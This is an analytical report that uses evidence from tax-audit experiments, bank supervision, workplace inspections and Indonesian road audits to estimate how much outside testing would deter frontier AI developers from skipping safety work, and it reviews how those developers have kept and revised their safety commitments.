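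In *40 years of tax evasion games*, Alm and Malézieux (2020) collected the data on individual participants from 70 papers. They looked separately at whether people cheated and at how much the cheats hid, and found that audits and fines affected these two decisions differently. A single figure for the effect of audits can therefore mislead. A higher audit rate might persuade some people to become honest while the remaining cheats hide as much as before, or it might make all the cheats hide slightly less. Similarly, if AI developers were tested more often, fewer of them might cut corners, or the same number might do so but to a lesser extent.

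Participants don't treat the games purely as gambles. Malézieux found that people comply more when the experimenters describe the task as paying tax than when they use neutral language, even though the odds and the money stay the same. People also comply more when the tax money is redistributed. Students comply less than other participants, so games played by students may exaggerate how much ordinary taxpayers cheat.

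A bigger limitation is that the stakes in the laboratory are small. Participants risk a few dollars in an afternoon, and they know the exact odds of an audit. Company managers deciding whether to delay a major product know neither the odds nor the consequences of getting caught, and they may not bear the loss themselves. The laboratory results are good evidence that people respond to audit rates, but we can't infer much from them about how strongly a company would respond.

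### What the field experiments show together

Since the Minnesota experiment, governments have tested many kinds of messages to taxpayers. The best recent review is *Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2025). About a quarter of the taxpayers in these experiments complied without any message. A simple reminder raised that share by 2.7 percentage points. Adding a message about audits or penalties raised it by another 3.2 points, while adding a moral appeal raised it by only another 1.4.

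A deterrent message therefore raised compliance from about 25% to 31%, but almost half of that increase came from the reminder. Comparing a threatening letter with no letter overstates the effect of deterrence because the difference includes the effect of being reminded. Comparing the two Danish letters avoids this problem.

The review draws on about a thousand estimates from up to 71 interventions, according to a summary by Antinyan and Asatryan (2024). The definition of compliance varies between interventions, and many measure whether people pay a bill, which is easier to observe than whether they hide income. The messages work better on people who are already late with a payment. Antinyan and Asatryan also warn that researchers may have been more likely to report favourable results, even though these are randomised trials, so the true average effect could be smaller than 3.2 points.

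Whether taxpayers believe the threat of enforcement appears to matter too. J-PAL's *Improving tax compliance through reminder messages for taxpayers* advises governments to keep deterrent messages simple, back them with a believable threat of enforcement and aim them at people who can evade tax most easily. In Minnesota, people who already knew that the department checked returns, because it had corrected their previous one, reported more income when they received the audit letter.

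### Cuts to US tax enforcement

Nearly all of this evidence is about increases in the risk of an audit. The US Internal Revenue Service lost many of its enforcement staff in 2025, which could eventually show what happens when the risk falls. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study of whether taxpayers have cheated more as a result.

It is early for such a study. Most people filed their 2025 returns in spring 2026, and measuring hidden income requires thorough audits of those returns. Even in Minnesota's small experiment, the department expected to wait until well into the next year for its audit results. A fall in audit revenue wouldn't show whether cheating had changed, because fewer auditors find less unpaid tax even if taxpayers behave as before.

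The Danish results suggest that if audits became rarer, most wage earners would still pay their taxes because their employers would still report their wages. Any increase in cheating should appear first among people with business income. It might take several years, since people may not notice the change straight away.

### The size and shape of the response

The experiments suggest that taxpayers do cheat less when audits become more likely, but only moderately on average. The effect is close to zero where cheating is already difficult and much larger where it is easy. For AI testing, the average effect matters less than how much corner-cutting there is to deter, and nobody has measured that with random audits, as the Danish agency did for tax cheating.

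Taxpayers also seem to respond gradually to a higher chance of audit. People who got the Danish letter stating a 100% chance reported more than those whose letter stated 50%. In the simplest version of the running example, every developer cuts corners until the test probability reaches 0.4, and then they all stop. If taxpayers behaved like this with a threshold below 50%, the two letters would have had the same effect. Taxpayers probably have different thresholds, and they can hide less without becoming completely honest.

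Developers can also skip only part of the required safety work. Suppose that a developer in the running example gains $40 million by skipping all of it, $20 million by skipping half, and so on in proportion. Smaller cuts are harder to detect. The chance that a test detects them is proportional to the square of the share skipped, so it is 50% if the developer skips everything but only 12.5% if it skips half. Getting caught still costs $200 million. The most profitable share to skip is then 0.2 divided by the probability of being tested, up to a maximum of 100%.

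| Tests out of 120 | Test probability | Share of safety work skipped |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.1 | 100% |
| 24 | 0.2 | 100% |
| 48 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 96 | 0.8 | 25% |
| 120 | 1 | 20% |

Under these assumptions, the first 24 tests don't reduce the amount of work developers skip. The next 24 halve it, and halving it again takes another 48. Even when testing is certain, developers still skip some work because those omissions are too small to be worth avoiding.

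The field experiments can't show whether real behaviour follows this curve at low audit probabilities, because the Danish and Minnesota letters announced audit risks of 50% or more, far above what taxpayers normally face. With 12 tests for 120 opportunities, AI evaluators would be choosing between probabilities such as 0.1 and 0.2. The effect of a letter that guarantees an audit is a poor guide to the effect of such a small increase.

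## Does it matter how closely developers believe they are watched?

A developer deciding whether to cut a corner acts on the perceived test probability, which is the developer's own estimate of the chance of a test and may be quite different from the real chance. In the running example, evaluators who run 12 tests a year cover one test opportunity in ten, well below the deterrence threshold of 0.4. But if all six developers believed the chance was 0.4, those 12 tests would deter them as well as 48 tests would.

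Taxpayers tend to overestimate the chance of an audit, which seems to benefit tax authorities. It is less clear that people act on their estimates. In an experiment in Uruguay, business owners paid more tax after the government told them about audits, even though the information lowered their estimate of the risk.

### The Uruguayan letters

For *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2023) worked with a national tax authority to send letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. The detailed results are in the 2021 revision of a working paper of the same title (Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues, 2017). More than three-quarters of the firms had five or fewer employees, and they paid an average of about $11,800 a year in tax, mostly value added tax (VAT). Their VAT invoices were on paper, and the authority could check them only by auditing the firm, so these firms had much more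 room to cheat than most Danish taxpayers.

About 16,400 of the firms received one of four letters, chosen at random. The basic letter contained general information about the tax authority, and the other three added a short message to it. The researchers compared each message with the basic letter, so the effect of simply getting official mail cancels out.

| Message added to the basic letter | Extra VAT paid, first year | Extra VAT paid, second year |
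|---|---|---|
| The chance of an audit and the usual penalty | 7.0% | 3.2% (not significant) |
| A warning that evasion doubles the chance of an audit | 7.1% | 3.2% (not significant) |
| Public services that the evaded tax could pay for | 5.1% | 0.4% (not significant) |

The first-year effects are fairly large. If these firms evaded VAT at the estimated national rate of 26%, a 7% rise in payments would remove about a fifth of the evasion. Bérgolo and colleagues put the reduction at 27% by dividing 7 by 26, but the 7% is a share of tax paid and the 26% is a share of tax owed.

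The researchers also tested whether firms responded to the numbers in the letter. To vary those numbers without inventing them, they drew a random sample of 50 similar firms for each recipient and reported the audit rate and average penalty in that sample. Averages vary between samples this small, so the letters truthfully gave audit probabilities from 2% to 25% and penalties from 15% to 68% of the evaded tax. The true averages were 11.7% and 30.6%. The audit probability was for the next three years, because an audit in Uruguay covers the previous three years of returns.

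Firms told that an audit was more likely did not pay more VAT. Each extra percentage point in the stated chance changed payments by −0.06%, and the margin of error rules out an increase above about 0.4%. The standard economic model of tax evasion, fitted to Uruguayan conditions, predicts an increase of 4.5%. The size of the penalty made no detectable difference either. Some owners may have skimmed the letter or doubted its figures, but this probably doesn't explain the result. Even if each extra point in the letter had moved an owner's belief by only a tenth of a point, the model would still predict a larger response than the researchers found.

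Nine months later, the researchers asked some of the owners how likely they were to be audited in the next three years. Owners who had received no information about audits estimated the chance at 40.7% on average, about three and a half times the true figure. Those who had received the audit statistics estimated it at 35.2%. The letter had apparently made owners think audits were less likely, but it still raised tax payments.

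The survey is the weaker part of the study. The comparison used only 502 owners' answers, and about 42% of the owners without audit information answered exactly 50%, which people sometimes do when they are unsure. Excluding these answers, the average was still 34.1%. Cause and effect could also run the other way. The authority audits suspected evaders more often, so owners who had started paying more tax could reasonably expect fewer audits.

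### A threat of 25% or 50%

The authority sent a more direct threat to another 4,048 firms, which it considered high-risk. It told half of them that they had a 25% chance of being audited the following year and the other half that they had a 50% chance, and it committed to auditing at those rates. Bérgolo and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the VAT the two groups paid.

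However, their estimate is not especially close to zero. It implies that firms with a 50% chance of audit paid about 5% more VAT than firms with a 25% chance, with a margin of error from about 2% less to 12% more. For all taxes combined, the gap was about 6% and statistically significant. Some of that may be a rebound, since the 50% group's payments had fallen relative to the 25% group's in the year before the letters. The evidence that firms ignore the odds is therefore strong for low audit rates but much weaker for a jump from 25% to 50%.

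### Fear and its rivals

Bérgolo and colleagues think the letters worked by frightening people. They draw on a psychological theory called risk-as-feelings, in which a frightening prospect provokes a quick emotional reaction that takes little account of the odds. Psychologists call this "probability neglect." In a US government survey they cite, 61% of taxpayers said that fear of an audit influenced whether they reported their income honestly.

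The researchers considered several other explanations. Owners may normally forget about audits, so that any reminder makes them more careful. That could explain why payments rose while the perceived risk fell, but a reminder of a high risk should then work better than a reminder of a low one. They also argue that the effect of a reminder should have faded faster than it did. People may treat all very small probabilities alike, but 25% and 50% are not very small. The person who opened the letter might not have been the one who decided how much tax to pay, but this is unlikely to matter much in a firm with three employees, and the firms did respond.

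Fear can explain all the main results, but the researchers did not measure how frightened these owners were. Their theory also doesn't easily explain why the message about public services, which didn't mention audits, raised payments by 5.1% in the first year. Part of the 7% increase may have come from getting any pointed message from the tax authority, though the effects of the audit messages seemed to last longer.

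Small taxpayers seem to react much more to the prospect of an audit than to its exact probability. In a German experiment with a local church tax that Bérgolo and colleagues discuss, stated probabilities of 10%, 20% and 50% had statistically indistinguishable effects. The Danish letters appear to contradict the Uruguayan ones, because Danes reported more income when the stated chance of an audit was 100% than when it was 50%. But Bérgolo and colleagues point out that the difference was only 0.025% of reported income, since third-party reports left most Danes with little to correct. The Danish letters also compared a possible audit with a certain one, and people may treat certainty differently.

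### How people behave after an audit

An audit may change how likely people think they are to be audited again. They may conclude that audits are more common than they had thought and become more honest. Or they may assume that the auditors won't be back for a while and cheat more. Economists call the second reaction the bomb-crater effect, after the First World War soldiers who sheltered in craters because they thought a bomb was unlikely to hit the same place twice.

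Mittone reported a drop in tax compliance after audits in laboratory experiments published in 2006. To find the belief behind this drop, Kasper and Rablen (2023), in *Tax compliance after an audit*, paid participants for accurate estimates of their audit risk. When participants knew the exact probability, both their estimates and their compliance still fell after an audit, although the experimenters reminded them of the true figure in every round. When participants knew only that the probability was constant, their estimates fell less and the drop in compliance was no longer statistically significant. In another version, the experimenters audited whoever complied least. Participants then complied more after an audit, because they learned from it that others were more honest than they had assumed.

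Part of the laboratory effect may be an artefact, because someone who already reports all their income can't become more honest after an audit, only less. Once Kasper and Rablen corrected for this, compliance rose after an audit even among participants who knew the odds of being audited. They also cite a 2022 experiment by Kasper and Alm in which people cheated more after declaring all their income, whether or not they had just been audited.

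Tax records mostly show that people comply better after an audit. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2019) studied a British programme that selected more than 53,000 tax returns at random for audit. An average audit recovered about £830 directly, and the same person then paid another £1,230 over the next five years. In the published version, Advani and colleagues (2023) attribute 60–65% of audit revenue to later changes in behaviour. Only people whose returns contained errors changed their behaviour, and the researchers found no bomb-crater effect.

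In Britain, the improvement in reporting after an audit lasted for many years for pensions but faded within about four years for self-employment income and dividends. Changed beliefs about the risk of an audit don't explain this difference well, because they should affect all kinds of income equally. Advani and colleagues think the tax authority's own knowledge explains it. Once auditors know someone's pension, a lower figure the next year looks suspicious, but self-employment income varies so much that an old figure soon becomes useless.

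Individual American taxpayers responded similarly to random audits. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2018) found that they paid more tax after an audit, but that the increase was brief for income that no third party reported. A 2015 draft of the study put the average increase in reported taxable income at $1,109 a year, or 2.7%. Reported self-employment income rose by 7.5% and wages by less than 0.5%. Sophisticated taxpayers responded less than others.

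American corporations showed something closer to the bomb-crater effect. In *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior*, DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2015) found that corporations gradually became more aggressive in reducing their taxes for a few years after an audit, then pulled back sharply. The researchers think the companies were responding strategically to the risk of another audit. Aggressive tax planning can be legal, so this is not direct evidence of more cheating. But these companies are a better guide to frontier developers than Uruguayan shopkeepers or students in laboratory experiments, because they have professional advisers and deal with the authorities repeatedly.

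The kind of audit also matters. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) compared self-employed Americans who were audited with similar people who were not. Face-to-face audits that began before the next year's return raised reported tax by an average of 42% over the following two years. Postal audits at the same stage lowered it by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second, although later postal audits raised it. The researchers don't know why the timing matters, and matched comparisons are less reliable than experiments that assign audits at random. In an earlier survey, most people who had been audited by post said they had never been audited. A developer might similarly dismiss a quick run of automated questions, or learn from it how little the evaluators notice.

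### Could evaluators bluff frontier developers?

Evaluators would need far fewer tests if developers overestimated the chance of a test as much as the Uruguayan owners overestimated the chance of an audit, by a factor of about 3.5. In the running example, 14 tests a year would then produce a perceived test probability of just over 0.4, enough to deter all six developers. If developers judged the probability accurately, deterring all six would take 48 tests a year.

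Developers are unlikely to stay that wrong for long, because they would be tested far more often than Uruguayan firms are audited. A firm with an 11.7% chance of an audit over three years can expect one about every 25 years, so its owner learns little from experience. Each developer in the example has 20 test opportunities a year. A developer that believed the chance of a test at each opportunity was 0.4 would expect about eight tests a year, but with only 12 tests shared among six developers, it would see about two. If its belief were correct, the probability of seeing two or fewer would be only 0.4%, so within a year the developer would have good reason to abandon that belief.

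Developers also have better information than this calculation assumes. They usually have to give evaluators access before a test, so they know exactly how often they are tested. They can estimate an evaluator's workload from its staff numbers and published totals. When the UK institute lost early access to American models for 17 days, the companies that made them knew it had become much less likely to test them. Developers can more easily misjudge a new evaluator with no record. The EU AI Office gained its power to fine companies only in August 2026, and developers can't yet know how often it will evaluate models itself.

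Fear would probably also work less well on a frontier developer. The Uruguayan researchers excluded the largest firms partly because a letter might never reach the person who made the decisions. At a frontier developer, lawyers and several managers may discuss whether to shorten a safety test, and somebody is likely to ask how probable a test really is. Individual employees can still be afraid, especially if they have to sign a statement that the work is complete. The tax experiments don't show whether that fear would change a company's decision.

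As in von Stengel's model, a developer can safely relax once evaluators have used up a fixed number of tests. Evaluators can avoid this by giving each test opportunity an independent one-in-ten chance of being used, so that developers can't use past tests to predict future ones. The total would still average 12 tests a year, but it would vary, falling between 9 and 15 in about 70% of years, so evaluators would need some spare capacity.

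The British tax results suggest another way to make a test's influence last. Knowledge about a single model may go out of date within months, like an old figure for self-employment income. If evaluators also learn how a developer organises its safety work, and the developer keeps the same procedures, they will more easily notice when a later release departs from those procedures.

### Making scrutiny visible

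Experience strongly affects beliefs about enforcement. Among the Uruguayan owners who had received no audit information, those with a recent audit put the chance of another at 63.9%, compared with 38.1% for the rest. Kasper and Rablen also cite several studies in which taxpayers became more honest after seeing someone else audited.

Published results could do the same for AI testing. If evaluators test one developer and publish the results, the other five learn that testing is happening, what it covers and whether it catches anything. If the results stay confidential, only the tested developer learns this, which is another drawback of the US centre's decision to stop publishing its reports. A yearly total of tested models is less useful because it doesn't show which risk areas the evaluators covered or how thoroughly.

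Publishing testing plans regularly would probably work better than making one dramatic announcement, because the effect of the Uruguayan audit letters halved in the second year. Evaluators could publish the number of tests they plan for the coming year, broken down by risk area and depth, and later report how many they completed. Developers could then use that record to judge whether to believe the next plan.

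### Should evaluators keep the odds secret?

Tax authorities rarely publish audit rates in enough detail for a business to work out its own risk. One reason may be that owners would lower their estimates of that risk, as those in the Uruguayan survey did when they learned the true odds. Bérgolo and colleagues are unsure whether publishing the rate would reduce compliance, because the owners who lowered their estimates paid more anyway. Kasper and Rablen's experiment gives some further support for secrecy, since people who didn't know the odds relaxed less after an audit.

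Whether secrecy would help AI evaluators depends on how much they test. Suppose the six developers guess their chance of being tested as 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65. Three of the guesses are above the threshold of 0.4, so those three developers comply. If evaluators run only 12 tests, announcing this would lead all six to cut corners, so secrecy deters three developers, at least until they learn the truth. If evaluators run 49 tests, secrecy still deters only three, while a credible announcement would deter all six.

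Evaluators that test often therefore gain by publishing their testing rates, while those that test rarely are tempted to hide them. If some evaluators publish their rates and others refuse, developers will suspect that the ones that refuse test very little. Secrecy would also make it easier for a government to cut the number of tests without outsiders noticing, although developers would soon notice.

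Even if evaluators publish how often they test overall, they need to hide each choice of what to test until the developer has finished its own safety work and recorded what it did. If a developer learns in March that evaluators will test only the hacking abilities of its June release, it can do the safety work on hacking properly and cut corners on biology.

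## Do companies respond to inspection as taxpayers do?

Companies do respond to inspection. The best evidence comes from a group of American savings banks that lost most of their supervisors in 1983 and made riskier loans until new supervisors arrived. Most studies of workplaces, road projects and industrial pollution support the same conclusion. It is harder to say whether AI developers respond, because nobody has separated the effect of outside tests from the effects of other changes in the industry.

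### The savings banks that lost their supervisors

In the early 1980s, twelve regional offices supervised America's savings banks, which mainly lent money for homes. In September 1983 the office for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, chiefly to be near a major airport. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned. Only two of those who stayed worked in the field, and they divided almost 500 savings banks between them.

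Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, treated the move as a natural experiment because supervision fell sharply in one district for reasons unrelated to the banks there, while federal rules stayed the same across the country. Examinations in the district fell by 28%, and most of the remaining ones lasted part of a day instead of several days.

Congress had recently let savings banks invest more in commercial property and construction, which was riskier than lending for homes. After the move, the share of these investments rose on average about 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the district than elsewhere, and the gap passed 7 points by the end of 1985. Early in 1986 the other districts lent 250 staff for six weeks of inspections, and the extra risk-taking stopped.

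The unsupervised banks also grew 15–21% more than banks elsewhere. Their capital, which absorbs losses, fell by about one percentage point as a share of their assets. Accounting devices made it appear to rise slightly, so anyone who relied on the banks' own reports would have thought the banks had become safer.

Parts of the district depended on oil, and falling oil prices might have pushed banks into new kinds of lending. To check this, Kandrac and Schlusche compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, since neither state produced much oil, and found the same pattern. Similar commercial banks in the district, which had a different supervisor, did not take more risks. The researchers attribute about 24 extra bank failures, which cost the government's insurance fund $5.4 billion, to the loss of supervision.

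This is strong evidence, although it comes from one event in one region. Most of the extra lending was probably legal, so the study is better evidence about risk-taking than about rule-breaking. Government insurance also made the temptation to take risks unusually strong, because owners kept the profits from risky loans while the public covered much of the loss. Frontier developers may face a similar temptation, since other people would bear most of the harm from a serious AI accident.

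The banks lost nearly all their supervision for two years, and a smaller change would presumably have had a smaller effect. But smaller differences in supervision also seem to matter. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, found that large banks that received more supervisory attention held safer loans than similar banks, yet grew just as fast and were just as profitable.

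### Random inspections of workplaces

California's workplace-safety agency inspects some workplaces at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, wages or sales.

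Costs fell by a larger percentage than the number of injuries, so the average cost per injury fell by about 19%. Inspections may have prevented serious injuries in particular, but a few very expensive cases can easily distort such an average.

As in the tax experiments, random selection makes these results much more reliable than a simple comparison. However, the study measures what happens after an inspector visits. The employer may fix hazards that the inspector points out, and may also worry about another visit. The study can't separate these effects, and it doesn't show how the possibility of an inspection affects workplaces that inspectors never reach. In the running example, the study is better evidence about the 12 test opportunities that evaluators use than about the other 108.

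### Certain audits of Indonesian roads

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment that measured the effect of the threat of an audit in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Villages normally had a 4% chance of a government audit, but officials told some of them that an audit was certain. Engineers then estimated what each road should have cost and compared this with what the village said it had spent.

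According to J-PAL, making audits certain reduced missing expenditure from 27.7% to 19.2%. That reduction justified the cost of the audits, but almost a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that knew the auditors were coming. The auditors may have missed a lot, or the penalties may have been too small to outweigh the gain. Audits worked best where village officials faced an election soon, probably because those officials had more to lose if they were caught.

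Some officials also switched to giving jobs to their relatives, a kind of corruption that auditors found harder to detect. AI developers could similarly move their corner-cutting to areas that tests cover badly.

Evaluators who can run only a few more tests may see little effect. Raising the chance of an audit by 96 percentage points reduced missing expenditure by 8.5 points. If the relationship were linear, raising the chance from 10% to 20% would have reduced it by only 0.9 points. The relationship may not be linear, and the experiment didn't test any probability between 4% and 100%.

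Olken also tried encouraging villagers to monitor the projects themselves, which had little effect on average. But Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that villagers' participation greatly reduced missing expenditure, but only where there was no government audit. Where there was an audit, villagers may have left the monitoring to the auditors, in which case the audits partly replaced the villagers' own scrutiny.

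### Pollution after the 2020 enforcement memo

On 26 March 2020, the US Environmental Protection Agency relaxed its enforcement because of the pandemic. According to Canary Media's *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases*, the agency stopped enforcing routine reporting where the pandemic made this difficult. It also suggested that it might not seek penalties from companies that exceeded their pollution limits for pandemic-related reasons.

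Persico and Johnson's *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths* compares counties with many industrial sites on the federal register of toxic releases with counties that had fewer. Pollution rose by 11.8% in the more industrial counties relative to the others. A chart in Grist's *The EPA cut back enforcement during COVID* shows particulate pollution rising after 26 March in 2020 but not in the three previous years.

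If the memo caused this, companies reacted within weeks, far faster than most taxpayers would notice a fall in audit rates. This is plausible because large companies employ people to read such memos. But the pandemic changed traffic, production and staffing at the same time, and may have changed them differently in industrial counties. The study also measured air quality, not the behaviour of individual sites. EDGI's *More Permission to Pollute* found that few facilities formally claimed the exemption, which makes the link less direct, although sites may have expected leniency without asking for it. The agency's head rejected the study's conclusions. This evidence is considerably weaker than that from the savings banks, which could be compared with similar commercial banks in the same places.

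### Reviews of corporate deterrence

Choosing a few striking studies can give a misleading picture. Simpson and colleagues reviewed the wider research on corporate crime for the Campbell Collaboration in 2014. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later meta-analysis of 80 estimates from 58 studies, looked separately at laws, punishments, regulatory policy such as inspections, and combinations of these. Among measures used alone, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and its effect was inconsistent.

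This counts somewhat against Becker's advice to rely on rare but very large penalties. It doesn't refute him, because a study can miss a real effect, and few governments have imposed penalties as large as his argument requires. Schell-Busey and colleagues also complained that researchers define corporate crime in different ways. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite, 2016) praised the meta-analysis but noted that most of the tests in it have limits. Braithwaite has long advocated "responsive regulation", in which a regulator begins with persuasion and turns to penalties if a company doesn't cooperate. Schell-Busey and colleagues think combining measures in this way is the most promising approach.

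Inspections don't always work, either. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, extra factory inspections did little to reduce pollution, though the experiment is mainly evidence about how inspectors choose their targets. Overall, companies seem to respond to inspection about as unevenly as taxpayers respond to audits. The response is largest where inspectors can recognise the problem and the company has something to lose.

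### How frontier developers differ from taxpayers

Having very few firms to watch mostly strengthens deterrence, because evaluators can get to know each one well. But it also gives each firm more bargaining power. A government that relies on one of six developers for its own AI systems may hesitate to punish that developer.

A developer that evaluators catch will still want the trust of the same evaluators and customers at the next test. Getting caught therefore harms it more than it harms a taxpayer who may never meet another auditor, which strengthens deterrence. But where access is voluntary, the evaluators also need the developer's cooperation at the next test, so they have a reason to be lenient.

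Vague standards weaken deterrence. Tax law defines income in great detail, while AI developers largely write their own safety rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the published safety policies of twelve companies and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as serious as pausing development. California can fine developers for breaking their own policies, but the researchers note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

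Suppose tests in the running example find half of the cut corners, but developers can successfully argue in half of those cases that their policy allowed the omission. The effective detection rate falls to 0.25, and the deterrence threshold doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. A vague rule could make a company do extra work for fear of breaking it, but a company that wrote the rule itself has less reason to worry.

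Taxpayers generally know what they earned, but a developer may not know what its model can do. This weakens deterrence if the sanction depends on evaluators finding a dangerous ability, because a developer that wrongly believes its model is harmless will expect a test to find nothing. If it puts the detection rate at 0.2 instead of 0.5, the probability of testing needed to deter it rises from 0.4 to 1. Penalties for skipping checks avoid much of this problem, because a developer knows which checks it skipped.

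**Competition.** Pressure from rivals usually weakens deterrence by raising the gain from an early launch. It can also make developers' choices depend on each other. Suppose that cutting a corner is worth $60 million to a developer when its rivals cut corners too, because it would otherwise fall behind, but only $20 million when they comply. The threshold is then 0.6 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. If evaluators use 48 of the 120 test opportunities, the test probability is 0.4, which lies between the two. Either universal compliance or universal corner-cutting can then persist, because no developer gains by changing alone. Temporarily raising the test probability above 0.6 could move the industry from cutting corners to complying, and 48 tests a year would then be enough to maintain compliance.

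A penalty can't exceed what a company is able to pay. If an accident caused $5 trillion of damage and the developer had $500 billion in assets, a court could recover at most a tenth of the damage. Liability is therefore a weaker deterrent against the largest harms. Stelling and colleagues add that some harms from AI could be irreversible, so companies might not be able to learn from accidents as airlines did. Developers' staff would also suffer in a global disaster, which gives them some reason to be careful, but that reason doesn't depend on how likely a test is.

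### How well developers have kept their promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for evidence that each company had done what it promised. They counted only evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024.

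The average score was 53%, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The White House had not set up a system to monitor the commitments.

The average does not measure the share of promises that companies kept. A company that guarded its model weights well but published nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves, could have scored poorly. Some companies also got credit for labelling AI-generated images and sound when they made no such products. The wording of the commitments made scoring harder too. Two researchers scored every question independently and agreed on only 76% of the answers before they discussed them.

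The scores allow a rough comparison between companies under more and less scrutiny. Six large developers that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Journalists and governments probably watch the six more closely. But the six also have more money and more staff to write safety documents, and some of the commitments suit companies that develop their own advanced models. These differences could explain the gap even if scrutiny had no effect.

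Later promises have been fairly weak. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing policy on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the field's newness can't fully explain the low scores. The scores measure what companies promise, and an evaluator can only catch a company breaking promises it has made.

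### Changing the promise instead of breaking it

A developer that finds a commitment inconvenient can also rewrite it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced commitments through twelve revisions of safety policies by seven developers. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened or removed a commitment or moved it to another document. The revisions also added 173 commitments, and counting these as changes lowers the share to 48%.

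Developers often failed to mention what they had changed. When a developer published an account of its revision, readers could not fully identify 64% of the changes from that account. The figure was 70% for changes that weakened a commitment and 52% for changes that strengthened one. For example, in an early policy, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation, and OpenAI left this out of its list of changes.

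Zhu doesn't infer that companies meant to hide anything. The people who write such lists may simply be keener to describe new measures than abandoned ones. The exact figures are also somewhat uncertain, because AI models did much of the classification and no second person checked it independently. The models' classifications differed most on whether a developer had announced a change fully or only in part. If partial announcements are counted as announcements, 30% of the changes were silent.

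A developer can save money by rewriting a commitment instead of breaking it. If it drops a promised round of biology tests, it saves as much as it would by skipping them, and it breaks no rule. Raising the probability of testing can't deter this and might even encourage it, much as certain audits in Indonesia encouraged officials to hire their relatives. Laws that set their own minimum standards would make it harder for developers to escape their obligations this way.

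Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July that a separate outside review had also found leading companies quietly backing away from some of their safety protocols. The same week, AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that Anthropic came first in a twice-yearly safety ranking in which the industry as a whole did poorly. Such rankings rely on experts' judgement, so they are better for comparing companies than for measuring how much safety work any of them skipped.

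### Shorter tests and less openness

Testing time has fallen sharply for at least some models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI's testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, a more capable model released in 2025. People involved said the tests had become less thorough. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, one tester called the change reckless. OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

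Both sides could be partly right. Automated tests can do in hours what used to take weeks, but a team of experts looking for an unexpected weakness can't speed up as easily, so the number of days is a poor measure of how much safety work a developer did. The report also compares only two models from one company.

OpenAI has meanwhile given some outside testers deeper access. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving them early versions of models, some with fewer safeguards, and letting several groups read the models' step-by-step reasoning. In September 2026 the company said outside groups would be able to assess models during training. According to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*), it named no partners and set no terms for their access. Huo (2026, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*) reports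 that Anthropic is also expanding its work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the evaluators' independence and the quality of the science.

Companies have become less open with the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores how much major AI companies disclose about their models, gave an average of 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. The index covers much more than safety reports, and its average can fall because it adds secretive companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these five want to avoid a bad score but see little benefit in a very good one. If so, public rankings may deter the worst behaviour but encourage little beyond that.

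### Has more scrutiny made developers more careful?

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change their safety policies. Zhu compared three revisions from before the law took effect with five from after.

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Changes not fully identifiable from the developer's account | 60% | 67% |
| Changes to existing commitments that weakened them | 78% | 72% |

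Developers became slightly less open about their changes and weakened slightly fewer commitments. There were only eight revisions in all, so both differences could easily be due to chance. Different companies also revised their policies in the two periods, so the figures partly compare one company with another. Zhu does not claim that the law caused either change.

A larger sample would not solve every problem. The most capable models attract the most scrutiny. In summer 2026, for instance, the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at first so that officials could assess its abilities. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, note that the government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities. If heavily tested models turn out to have more safety problems, that may be because officials chose the riskiest ones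 to test. As testing has grown, competition, public concern and the models themselves have also changed for every developer at once, so there is no comparison group like the savings banks in the other districts.

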